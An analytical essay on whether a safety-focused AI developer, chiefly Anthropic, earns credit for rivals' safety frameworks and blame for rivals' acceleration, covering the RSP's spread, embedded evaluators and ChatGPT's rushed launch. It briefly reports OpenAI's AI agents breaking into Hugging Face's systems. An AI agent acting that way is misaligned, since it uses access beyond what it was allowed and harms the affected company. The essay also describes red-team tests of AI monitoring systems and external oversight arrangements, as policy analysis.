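# Credit and blame for how rivals respond to a safety-focused AI developer

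## The claim to credit, the charge of acceleration, and what symmetry means

A safety-focused AI developer is a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence because it believes the technology will be safer if it takes part. The best-known example is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with six other former researchers from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. As Dubach explains in *Two Anthropics*, they reasoned that powerful AI would arrive whether or not careful companies helped build it, so careful companies should stay at the frontier, the leading edge of what AI models can do. From there they could compete on safety, which would push other companies to raise their own standards.

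The second half is a claim about what other people will do, and it has started a dispute. Critics ask why Anthropic should get credit when a competitor improves its testing but no blame when a competitor rushes. The question applies to any developer that gives the same reason for joining in. In this section, the *entrant* is any such developer, and a *rival* is a competitor whose conduct changes, or supposedly changes, in response to it. The *safety effect* is the change in rivals' safety practices that the entrant causes. The *speed effect* is the faster or riskier development by rivals that the entrant causes. A rival that becomes safer or faster after the entrant arrives is an example of one of these effects only if the entrant caused the change.

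### How the race to the top works

Amodei uses the term *race to the top* for competition in which developers push one another to match safety practices. The phrase reverses the more familiar race to the bottom, in which each company cuts corners because the others do. The aim, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is to make AI companies compete on safety. Two months later, in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave a fuller account of how this works, describing several routes by which one company's practices spread to others.

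The simplest way to influence rivals is publication. Anthropic develops a technique for shaping a model's behaviour or preventing its misuse, then publishes it so that other companies can adopt it. A rival that finds the technique useful can adopt it without changing its views on safety, and Anthropic has already paid for the research.

Recruiting puts pressure on rival companies. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and he thinks people underestimate them because they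 are implicit and decentralised.

Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of the risks of AI, which are meant to improve the public's oversight of the whole industry. These affect rivals indirectly, through voters, officials and eventually legislation. In an October 2026 post, Amodei cited Anthropic's part in SB 53, a California AI safety law, as one of nine commercially costly decisions that had made AI safer. Unlike credit for a practice that rivals copy, credit for helping to pass a law does not depend on their free choice, because the law binds them either way.

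The recruiting story is the most concrete evidence for the mechanism, and it rests on Amodei's word. He does not say what X was in any instance, and he reports that companies became interested, but not that they changed their practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who finds the dynamic appealing on the whole, worries that candidates may cite X because they want a job at Anthropic and need to fit its culture, which gives the other company a false idea of how much X matters to recruits.

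The same market forces can also weaken safety practices. According to the October post, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse are so strict that they block some legitimate work, and competitors sometimes sell against the company by advertising more permissive models. Customers who choose those models reward the less restrictive seller, so a visible safety practice can give a rival a reason to be less strict. This complicates the theory of a race to the top but does not refute it, because Amodei presents that race as a counterweight to the race to the bottom and never claims that it would end it.

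The claim is also narrower than the slogan "race to the top" suggests. Amodei says the slogan does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a critical post by Steven Adler, acknowledges that Anthropic has not said a race to the top would be enough by itself. Adler objects that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. A safety-focused developer can deserve credit for that pressure without having made the most careless company any safer.

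### The charge that a strong competitor makes others hurry

A safety-focused company that becomes a strong competitor threatens to take customers, investors and staff from its rivals. They can respond by matching its safety practices. They can also release their next model sooner, spend more on the one after that, and shorten the steps in between. Critics often cite the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which OpenAI reportedly hurried because it expected Anthropic to release a chatbot first.

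"Acceleration" can mean leaking capabilities or worsening race dynamics, a distinction drawn in *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's model releases. If a company publishes research that makes models markedly better, its competitors may progress faster, but that does not mean OpenAI will skimp on red-teaming (attacking its own model to find faults) or invest less in alignment (making a model's aims match its makers' intentions). The distinction is useful, and each half of the charge needs its own evidence. But even if a rival keeps every test, building the same models sooner gives everyone outside the company less time to prepare, so the speed effect should include both leaked capabilities and race dynamics.

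Anthropic's own pace is a separate question from how its rivals respond. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. If that pace is reckless, Anthropic is directly responsible for it, whatever its rivals do. The same applies to credit. Anthropic had its most capable class of models, called Mythos, in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June while it strengthened its safeguards. Amodei says the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. This restraint may be admirable, but it is Anthropic's own, and it counts as a safety effect on rivals only if at least one of them held back because of it.

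Amodei writes in the November essay that the race to the top works better for the leading company because a leader can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension. He says Anthropic has tried to navigate it for six years, imperfectly and with many mistakes, and he believes its record validates the strategy as a whole.

This concession is important, though critics can easily read too much into it. Amodei grants a causal claim in general terms, without estimating the size of the effect or naming a rival that hurried. "The field" may include Anthropic, in which case some of the acceleration is just Anthropic's own fast progress. He also doesn't say that the acceleration was one of the mistakes. He presents it as a downside of the strategy that he thinks was worth accepting.

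Whether the acceleration was necessary depends on how much the race to the top needs a leader, and statements from Anthropic's side vary in strength on this. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, whose criticism prompted the October post, listed among his complaints a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's reply was milder, saying that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Press coverage made his claim stronger; *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) has him saying that the strategy works only there. By November he had added a footnote saying, in effect, that the race still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, but less powerfully. On the strictest version, an entrant must accept both the safety effect and the speed effect or have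 neither. On the November version, an entrant could accept slightly less influence on rivals' safety in order to accelerate them slightly less, so leading becomes a choice that it has to defend.

Mowshowitz took this up in December 2026. He reads Anthropic as racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, so that it can also race to the top, and he concludes that it draws its rivals into both races. He objects to this bargain on two grounds. He thinks what Anthropic regards as the top is still woefully inadequate, so pulling rivals up to it achieves little. He also thinks the benefits don't justify the race to superintelligence, since Amodei admits that a company can race to the top from second or joint first place. Mowshowitz goes somewhat beyond Amodei's text when he says that Amodei "admits" to the first race, because Amodei disowned exactly that description of his strategy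 and called for a slower pace in the same essay. Even with that correction, the core of Mowshowitz's reply holds, because the same conduct by Anthropic gives its rivals reason to be both safer and faster.

### Cause, responsibility, desert and remedy

Much of the disagreement comes from using "responsible" to mean four different things. An example helps separate them. Suppose a new bus company enters a busy route with seat belts in every bus and a fast timetable. To avoid losing passengers, the old company installs seat belts too, and its drivers begin to speed.

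Whether the newcomer *caused* the speeding is a question of fact that depends on what the old company's drivers would have done if the newcomer had stayed away.

Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry distinguishes the two, and takes moral responsibility to concern whether a person stands in the right relation to their actions for others to hold them accountable. In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, Vallentyne gives the example of someone who flicks a light switch that an enemy has secretly wired to a bomb. The person causes the explosion but is not responsible for it, because they had no way of knowing about the bomb. On Vallentyne's account, a person may be responsible for the foreseeable effects of a choice, but not for all its effects. An entrant in 2021 might have argued that it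 did not foresee the hurry, but after the November essay, Anthropic can hardly argue that about its future conduct.

*Desert* requires more than responsibility. An agent deserves blame for an outcome only if it is responsible for the outcome and acted wrongly, without a sufficient justification or excuse. A surgeon who removes a leg to save a life is responsible for the loss of the leg but deserves no blame. Credit has its own conditions, which may be stricter. The old bus company's passengers might not thank the newcomer if they learned that it had fitted seat belts only because the belts came free with the buses.

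Finally, someone may *owe a remedy*: compensation, repair, or help in putting a bad situation right. Vallentyne holds that responsibility for an outcome does not by itself entail such a duty. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, describes the widespread view that the fairness of making people compensate others depends at least partly on how responsible they are for the harm. But a person may also owe a remedy without being at fault. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, sketches an ethical responsibility of this kind and declines to define it by the causal relations between a person and an outcome. If Adams is right, an entrant that nobody could fairly blame could still owe something for the speed effect. Amodei prefers a fault-based rule, at least for legal liability. In the November essay he writes that AI companies should answer for harms they cause when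 they fail to take reasonable care.

A phrase such as "I take responsibility" can therefore mean very little or a great deal. When Amodei used it in October, he was answering for things Anthropic itself had done, including the remark about second place and a leaked draft bill, and not for what rivals had done in response. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* entry distinguishes retrospective responsibility, which concerns judging someone for past actions, from prospective responsibility, which concerns the duties they have from now on. A chief executive who says that the industry must slow down, and that his company will go first, accepts a prospective responsibility without admitting a retrospective one.

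### Three symmetries, and a fourth that does not follow

The complaint that credit and blame should go together can mean at least three things, and a person can accept one and reject another without contradiction.

*Symmetry of attribution* is the claim that if rivals' free choices do not prevent the entrant from getting credit, they do not prevent it from being blamed either. For example, a developer that takes credit for a rival's voluntary safety framework cannot reject blame for the rival's hurried launch merely because the rival chose it. The claim rules out only that defence, and the developer may have others.

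*Symmetry of proof* is the claim that both effects must meet the same standard of evidence. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework that ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models, in September 2023, and other developers later published frameworks of their own. If the order of dates is enough to show that the RSP produced the later frameworks, it is also enough to show that an Anthropic release produced a rival's early launch. One effect may still meet the standard when the other does not.

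Applying the same standard of proof to the safety effect and the speed effect complicates a common defence of the entrant. The defence relies on the first half of the founders' reasoning, that powerful AI will arrive regardless. If that is true, rivals were going to hurry anyway, and the speed effect is small. That may be right, but anyone who argues this way must also ask whether the same rivals were going to write safety frameworks anyway, given nervous customers, worried staff and watching governments. Likewise, a critic who wants internal documents before granting the safety effect cannot accept suggestive timing as proof of the speed effect.

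*Symmetry of desert* is the claim that an entrant that deserves credit for the safety effect also deserves blame for the speed effect. For example, anyone who praises the entrant for a rival's longer safety tests must also blame it for a rival's shorter ones. This is the most ambitious of the three symmetries and the one critics most want, but it is also the least secure. It holds only if both effects are real, rivals' choices don't prevent the entrant from deserving credit or blame, and the conditions for deserving blame are met whenever the conditions for deserving credit are. The surgeon's case shows how the last condition could fail, since the entrant may have had a justification for the harm, while doing good needs no justification.

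Credit and blame need not be equal in amount, though people sometimes infer from these claims that they must be. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident. The entrant's example alone would lower this to 6 per cent, and its competition alone would raise it to 11 per cent. The same rule of attribution covers both effects, but the entrant is responsible for a reduction of four percentage points and an increase of only one. With different figures, the harm could be larger. The entrant's share of responsibility for each effect may also differ. If five other companies were already pressing the rival to hurry and nobody else was pressing it to test, the entrant contributed much more to the testing than to the hurry. Symmetry determines whether an effect is attributed to the entrant, but estimating the size of that effect requires evidence.

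### The dilemma

The critics' central argument uses the concept of an *intervening choice*, a free and informed decision by a second agent that comes between a first agent's act and an outcome. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. The entrant claims credit for safety practices that rivals took up in response to it.
2. Rivals took up those practices by free and informed choice.
3. Rivals also sped up, or ran greater risks, in response to the entrant, and did so by free and informed choice.
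4. Either an intervening choice by a rival blocks the entrant's responsibility for what the rival does, or it does not.
5. If it does, the entrant is not responsible for the safety effect, and the credit goes.
6. If it does not, the entrant is responsible for the speed effect too, and the blame stays.
7. So the entrant must either give up the credit or accept the blame.

The argument is a good one, but three of its steps need more support. Premise 3, that rivals sped up because of the entrant, is an empirical claim that a critic has to establish. The either-or in premise 4 is a truth of logic only if the same rule governs good and bad outcomes. A defender could hold that rivals' free choices remove the entrant's responsibility for harm but not for benefit, though the defender would need a reason for this difference other than that it suits the entrant. Premise 6 goes too quickly from responsibility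 to blame. If rivals' choices do not shield the entrant, it is open to blame, but whether it deserves any depends on what it could foresee, what alternatives it had and whether it had a justification.

It would not help the entrant to deny that its rivals chose freely. It might say that competition left them no option but to adopt better practices, and Amodei does write of using market-like forces to "induce" responsible practices in the rest of the industry. But the more pressure the entrant claims to have put on its rivals' safety teams, the easier it is to believe that it put similar pressure on their release dates.

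People use the dilemma for two purposes, which should be kept separate. One is to charge the entrant with inconsistency. This charge relies on the entrant's own commitments, so the critic does not have to say which theory of responsibility is correct, only that the entrant applies one rule to good news and another to bad. There is some evidence for this. In September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher had warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards technologies that could kill everyone, Amodei told CNN that the man was criticising "the dynamic of the industry as a whole". Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* reports the remark alongside Amodei's description of Anthropic as a most responsible player. Together, these remarks attribute the good influence to the company but the excess speed to the industry's dynamic. It would be unfair to make much of this, however, because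 Amodei was interpreting somebody else's criticism in an interview, and two months later he put both effects in a single sentence under his own name.

An entrant can also answer the charge of inconsistency simply by no longer claiming credit, but that doesn't settle whether it is to blame. A developer that never claimed to influence its rivals might still have made the whole industry more reckless. The charge applies to some critics too, who dismiss the safety effect by saying that rivals made their own decisions, then blame Anthropic for those same rivals' haste.

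The critic needs far more than the dilemma to prove that the entrant is to blame. The critic must show that the speed effect happened, that the entrant caused it and could foresee it, that rivals' choices do not break the causal link, and that the entrant had no sufficient justification. Mowshowitz takes both effects as given and argues that the exchange was a bad one, rather than resting his case on inconsistency. Some defenders also accept the speed effect and argue about whether the exchange is worthwhile. One commenter on a forum thread about *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay of June 2026, reasoned that for middling estimates of the danger, a lab should keep racing if its better alignment outweighs the acceleration it brings to the industry.

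### The questions in order

Anyone judging the dispute should therefore take the questions one at a time, because the answer to each determines whether the next arises and in what form.

1. Did rivals adopt safer practices because of the entrant, or would they have adopted them anyway and at about the same time? If they would have, there is no credit to discuss, though the entrant may still be to blame for their speed.
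2. Did rivals move faster, or take greater risks, because of the entrant? The evidence must meet the standard that the judge applied to the safer practices.
3. Does a rival's free choice break the link between the entrant and the outcome, and if it does, does it break the link for good and bad outcomes alike?
4. Does credit demand something that blame does not, such as an intention to bring the outcome about?
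5. If the entrant deserves some credit and some blame, may a judge set the good effect against the bad one, or must the two stand side by side?
6. What would an entrant that accepted both effects have to do differently, and would it owe anyone a remedy for the harm already done?

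## Did rivals adopt safer practices because of the entrant?

Nobody can observe how Anthropic's rivals would have acted without it, so judging whether it made them safer requires indirect evidence. Most of that evidence bears on four questions.

1. *Order in time.* Did the rival change after the entrant acted?
2. *A known route.* Was there some way for the entrant's conduct to influence the people who made the rival's decision?
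3. *Testimony from inside the rival.* Do people who were there give the entrant as a reason?
4. *What would probably have happened otherwise.* Without the entrant, would the rival have made the same change, and when?

Suppose the old bus company fitted its seat belts three months after the newcomer arrived. If it had ordered the belts a year earlier, the newcomer had nothing to do with them. If it ordered them after the newcomer arrived, complaints from passengers who had ridden with both companies could plausibly have prompted the order, and a former manager's memory of the board discussing the newcomer's belts would be stronger evidence of influence. But if an existing law would have required belts six months later, the newcomer brought them forward by only six months. That matters to anyone who crashed in that time, though the newcomer deserves much less than full credit for the belts.

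The main question is whether rivals would have adopted the safer practices without the entrant. Dates, possible routes of influence and testimony are all evidence about this. If a rival made its decision before the entrant could have influenced it, the entrant was not a cause. A decision that came afterward is only weak evidence of influence, since many other things also happened before it. Causes can also overlap. If a new bus company and a law would each have led a rival to install seat belts on the same day, removing either one would change nothing, so a strict reading of the question gives credit to neither. It is more sensible to say that both contributed and neither was solely responsible.

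### The spread of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta with its own framework in February 2025. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

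Anthropic believes it is partly responsible for rivals adopting frameworks similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When it announced the third version of the RSP in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the first version would lead other companies to introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. It was confident that the RSP "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That description is fair for OpenAI, which took three months, but a stretch for Google DeepMind, which took eight. The claim is probably sincere, since the same post conceded that the RSP's capability thresholds had mostly failed to create the consensus about risk Anthropic had hoped for. But the evidence it offers shows only that the other frameworks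 came after the RSP, not that the RSP prompted them.

Rivals could plausibly have borrowed the RSP's structure, since it was public. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on it. They work outside Anthropic and criticise parts of the 2026 version, so their judgement is some evidence, though they don't say which companies they mean or how they know. The case is weakest on testimony from inside the rivals, which would be better evidence. Neither Anthropic nor Williams and Freund quote anyone who helped write a rival's framework and gives the RSP as the reason.

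One of several alternatives to Anthropic's explanation is that the evaluators who helped to develop the idea would have spread it anyway. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that renamed itself METR in December 2023, published its own description of responsible scaling policies on 26 September 2023, the same month as Anthropic's policy. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a forum post, mentions earlier work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on informal tests of models before release. If METR had pressed the idea on OpenAI by itself, OpenAI might well have produced some kind of framework within a year or so. Still, a nonprofit can argue for its proposal much more effectively once a leading developer has adopted it, because other developers can no longer say that no company could work under such a policy.

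The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI safety summit it hosted in November 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic did so in late October, and OpenAI announced at the same time that a new preparedness team would write a development policy of this general kind. The government's request came after the RSP and before OpenAI's framework, so it is another possible explanation for that framework, though not a fully separate one. The guidance that the government issued that week included "responsible capability scaling" among the practices it wanted to see, and the RSP was then the only published framework of the kind. Anthropic or METR may therefore have influenced OpenAI indirectly, through the government.

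The Seoul summit of May 2024 explains the later adopters' frameworks better than the RSP does. Sixteen companies, including Meta, promised there to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta had gone 16 months without following Anthropic's example and then published about a week before the Paris summit, so it was most likely responding to the deadline. METR's list of published policies, dated 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit opened, also includes Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Google DeepMind published a few days before the Seoul summit, which suggests that the summit influenced at least the company's choice of date.

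More recently, governments in California, New York and the European Union have started to require large developers to create and publish frameworks. These laws came too late to explain what OpenAI did in 2023, but they would probably have led the largest companies to adopt frameworks by about 2026 even if Anthropic had never written one. Anthropic says that the voluntary frameworks helped to shape the laws, as do Williams and Freund. If so, the laws are partly a result of the RSP, and Anthropic influenced the late adopters indirectly.

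The evidence best fits a modest version of Anthropic's claim, that it led rivals to adopt safety frameworks earlier and influenced the form those frameworks took. OpenAI may have adopted its framework several months sooner as a result, while the direct effect on Meta's timing was probably close to zero.

### What rivals copied, and the pledge to pause

The if-then form spread most clearly. Under it, a developer must add stricter safeguards if a model crosses some threshold of capability. By December 2025, METR was updating a survey of common elements of companies' policies. A shared form makes companies easier to compare, and legislators can write it into law, but outsiders can learn much less from it about how any company behaves.

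The most demanding part of the RSP was its pledge to pause. Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. This wording spread, at least in part, to OpenAI's first framework, which barred OpenAI from deploying a model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards, or from continuing to develop one that it rated above "high".

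Whether the obligation to pause also spread is less clear. Each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and Anthropic admitted that it was often unsure whether its own models had definitively crossed one. Even before February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that the company would really do so. If they were right, there is little reason to credit Anthropic with making other companies more willing to pause.

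The pledge also had an escape clause. Under the first RSP, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing on an imminent catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover another developer that was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI put a comparable clause in its own framework about six months later, in April 2025. Anyone who credits Anthropic with OpenAI's framework because of the dates should also hold it responsible for OpenAI's escape clause. Neither inference is safe, because a company that worries about its competitors could easily think of such a clause by itself. Still, rivals can copy weaknesses too. Williams and Freund fear that some will use Anthropic's dropped pledge as an excuse to lower their own commitments.

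Filters are better evidence of changed conduct than published plans, because a working filter on a product is itself a change in conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that some companies have put similar bioweapon classifiers in place, and it cites OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5. It is still unclear whether Anthropic's example caused OpenAI to do this. By then OpenAI had increasingly capable models, its own framework, and obvious reasons not to help anyone make a pathogen.

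The figure of 11 companies is a count of documents, so it doesn't show that 11 companies have safer practices. Mowshowitz (thezvi) has a similar worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He doubts that anyone could specify such a report in a way that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he doesn't exempt Anthropic, which wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its RSP. He thinks the reports are useful to the extent that the people who write them keep to the spirit of the exercise.

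### Embedded evaluators

The events of autumn 2026 left a much fuller record. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company to check on its safety (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and of the process that trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same that day.

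Altman answered a public proposal within a day and promised the same "employee-like" access, which is about as strong as evidence of influence on a pledge gets. He also had other reasons to promise something. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects his promise to the alarm that followed. That alarm explains why Altman was willing to make a promise, but it had been building for weeks, and it was Anthropic's announcement that led him to make this particular one on 12 September.

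Delivering the access took longer. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four study the safety or inner workings of AI models.

Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial at OpenAI that ended a month before either pledge and involved one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. The table compares this trial with Anthropic's terms for METR, reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and with OpenAI's terms for Apollo, the most detailed of OpenAI's four agreements.

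| | OpenAI's trial, 21 July to 11 August | Anthropic and METR, from October | OpenAI and Apollo, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One each from METR and Redwood | Six from METR | Six from Apollo |
| Length | Three weeks | "Ongoing", in Amodei's September pledge | Four months |
| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
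| Publication | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions | No veto for Anthropic; narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which employees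 the team talks to.

Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI is embedding evaluators at all, and with credible partners, but finds that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. The engagements are short pilots, the assessors cannot see the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits who they can speak to. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI replied to the general criticism in a statement to NPR (report carried by Boise State Public Radio). It said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

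Anthropic's record is better, though it has gaps too. In his review of Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz judged that neither company was delivering the full promise, because both have intellectual property to protect. METR is the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company, while a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Gyges doubts that even METR is independent enough, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. If these critics are right, a rival that matched Anthropic exactly would still lack a proper outside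 check.

### Measuring influence against the right baseline

OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise, but the size of that gap doesn't measure Anthropic's influence. Measuring that would require comparing what OpenAI did with what it would have done if Anthropic had announced nothing. OpenAI would surely have done something even then. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) called outside assessments critical to AI safety ten months before the pledge, and the company had given METR and Redwood access over the summer.

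The November programme is an improvement on that baseline. It involves more people for longer, and Apollo can say more about what OpenAI withholds than the summer evaluators could. Anthropic may deserve some of the credit, but there are other possible causes. In late September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included a promise of independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also points to pressure from the summer's incidents and from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI the same week, but the agreements took weeks to negotiate, so the lawsuit can't have prompted them. OpenAI did not give Anthropic as a reason for the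 programme, though a company's stated reason is not always its real one.

Former OpenAI employees give mixed evidence on this question. That autumn, the company fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had publicly promised, and nobody had a good answer. Another, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Both men may be aggrieved, and neither says that Anthropic's example decided anything. But Balesni's account does suggest that a public pledge could influence conduct by giving employees something to hold their managers to. That influence was limited in this case, since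 the negotiations continued anyway.

The order of events is limited evidence of who influenced whom, because a partisan can choose where to start. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. In July OpenAI hosted a very similar three-week exercise. OpenAI appears to follow Anthropic if the account starts in March, but if it starts in July, Anthropic's September pledge appears to follow OpenAI. METR took part in both exercises, and on 28 July it published its own proposal for the access that outside investigators need after an incident, so both companies may have been following METR.

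Outside pressure affected Anthropic as well. Reuters had reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. One of its sources said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The final terms came out a day after METR published a proposal for timely publication and openness about redactions. A company can lead its rivals on a practice and still be responding to pressure from evaluators and journalists.

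### How much credit the evidence supports

Anthropic's strongest claim to credit is for the timing and wording of Altman's pledge, since OpenAI probably would not have promised employee-like access on that date without Anthropic. It can reasonably share credit for OpenAI's 2023 framework with METR and the British government, and it has a weaker claim for Google DeepMind's. It probably deserves only a small and mostly indirect share of the credit for the frameworks that arrived around the Paris deadline and for the access that OpenAI actually granted in November.

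Even a small amount of credit matters, because AI models improve quickly enough that a safeguard adopted several months early may cover a whole generation of them. But almost all of this credit is for commitments, and nobody has yet shown how much safer any rival became as a result. The most useful new evidence would be for the people who drafted the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks to say whether they had the RSP in mind when they began and what they would have written without it.

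## Did rivals move faster because of the entrant?

The launch of ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a rival hurrying because of Anthropic. The evidence for it has to meet the same tests as the evidence on safety frameworks: whether the events happened in the right order, whether there is a known way Anthropic influenced the rival, whether people inside the rival said so, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

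### The hurried release of ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and kept it from the public while using it for safety research. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (11 June 2026, reprinted by Inside Retail), some OpenAI employees were also building a "super-assistant", while co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. At one point, OpenAI officials considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside the language model GPT-4. Then, in mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI, and Sam Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

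The case does well on all four tests. The launch came about two weeks after the rumours, which had reached the one person who could order it. Four people familiar with the matter described these events to Reuters, and the journalist Karen Hao gives much the same account in *Empire of AI* (2025). The March date is some evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the rumours.

The testimony has weaknesses, though. The sources are anonymous, and Hao and Reuters may have spoken to some of the same people. Reuters published more than three years after the launch, so its sources could have read other accounts by then. People at OpenAI might also prefer a story in which a competitor forced them to act.

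In February 2023, much closer to the events, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives worried that rival companies might release chatbots before GPT-4, and also hoped an early release would bring in useful feedback. The report did not single out Anthropic, but "rival companies" could include it, so this doesn't contradict the later reports. However, Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, so OpenAI had more than one competitor to worry about, and the wish for feedback had nothing to do with any of them.

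Anthropic's project was probably the main reason OpenAI launched its chatbot when it did, but it wasn't why OpenAI built one, since two teams there were already working on it.

Hurrying a launch can also make it riskier. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2023), evidently from reporting by Hao and Charlie Warzel, many OpenAI employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety functions, didn't realise that ChatGPT had launched. This suggests that the company gave its safety staff little chance to object, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped a particular test.

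### How many months were lost

If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in March 2023, the rumours brought the launch forward by three to four months. GPT-4 came out that March, so the date was realistic, but OpenAI had only considered that date, and product launches often slip.

In a February 2026 podcast, reported by NDTV, Amodei said Anthropic had withheld Claude because it feared starting an arms race. He thought the decision had probably gained the world "a few months" and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He had earlier put the delay at roughly six months, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Claude launched in March 2023, so without the delay it would have appeared in about September 2022. ChatGPT ended the world's wait some two and a half months after that, so the world gained less than the full six months.

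The two sides compare what happened with different alternatives. The dates in the first and last rows below are rough estimates based on these accounts.

| What Anthropic does | When the public probably gets its first chatbot of this kind |
|---|---|
| Builds Claude and releases it when ready | About September 2022 |
| Builds Claude and withholds it, but rumours spread (what happened) | 30 November 2022 |
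| Never builds Claude | About March 2023 |

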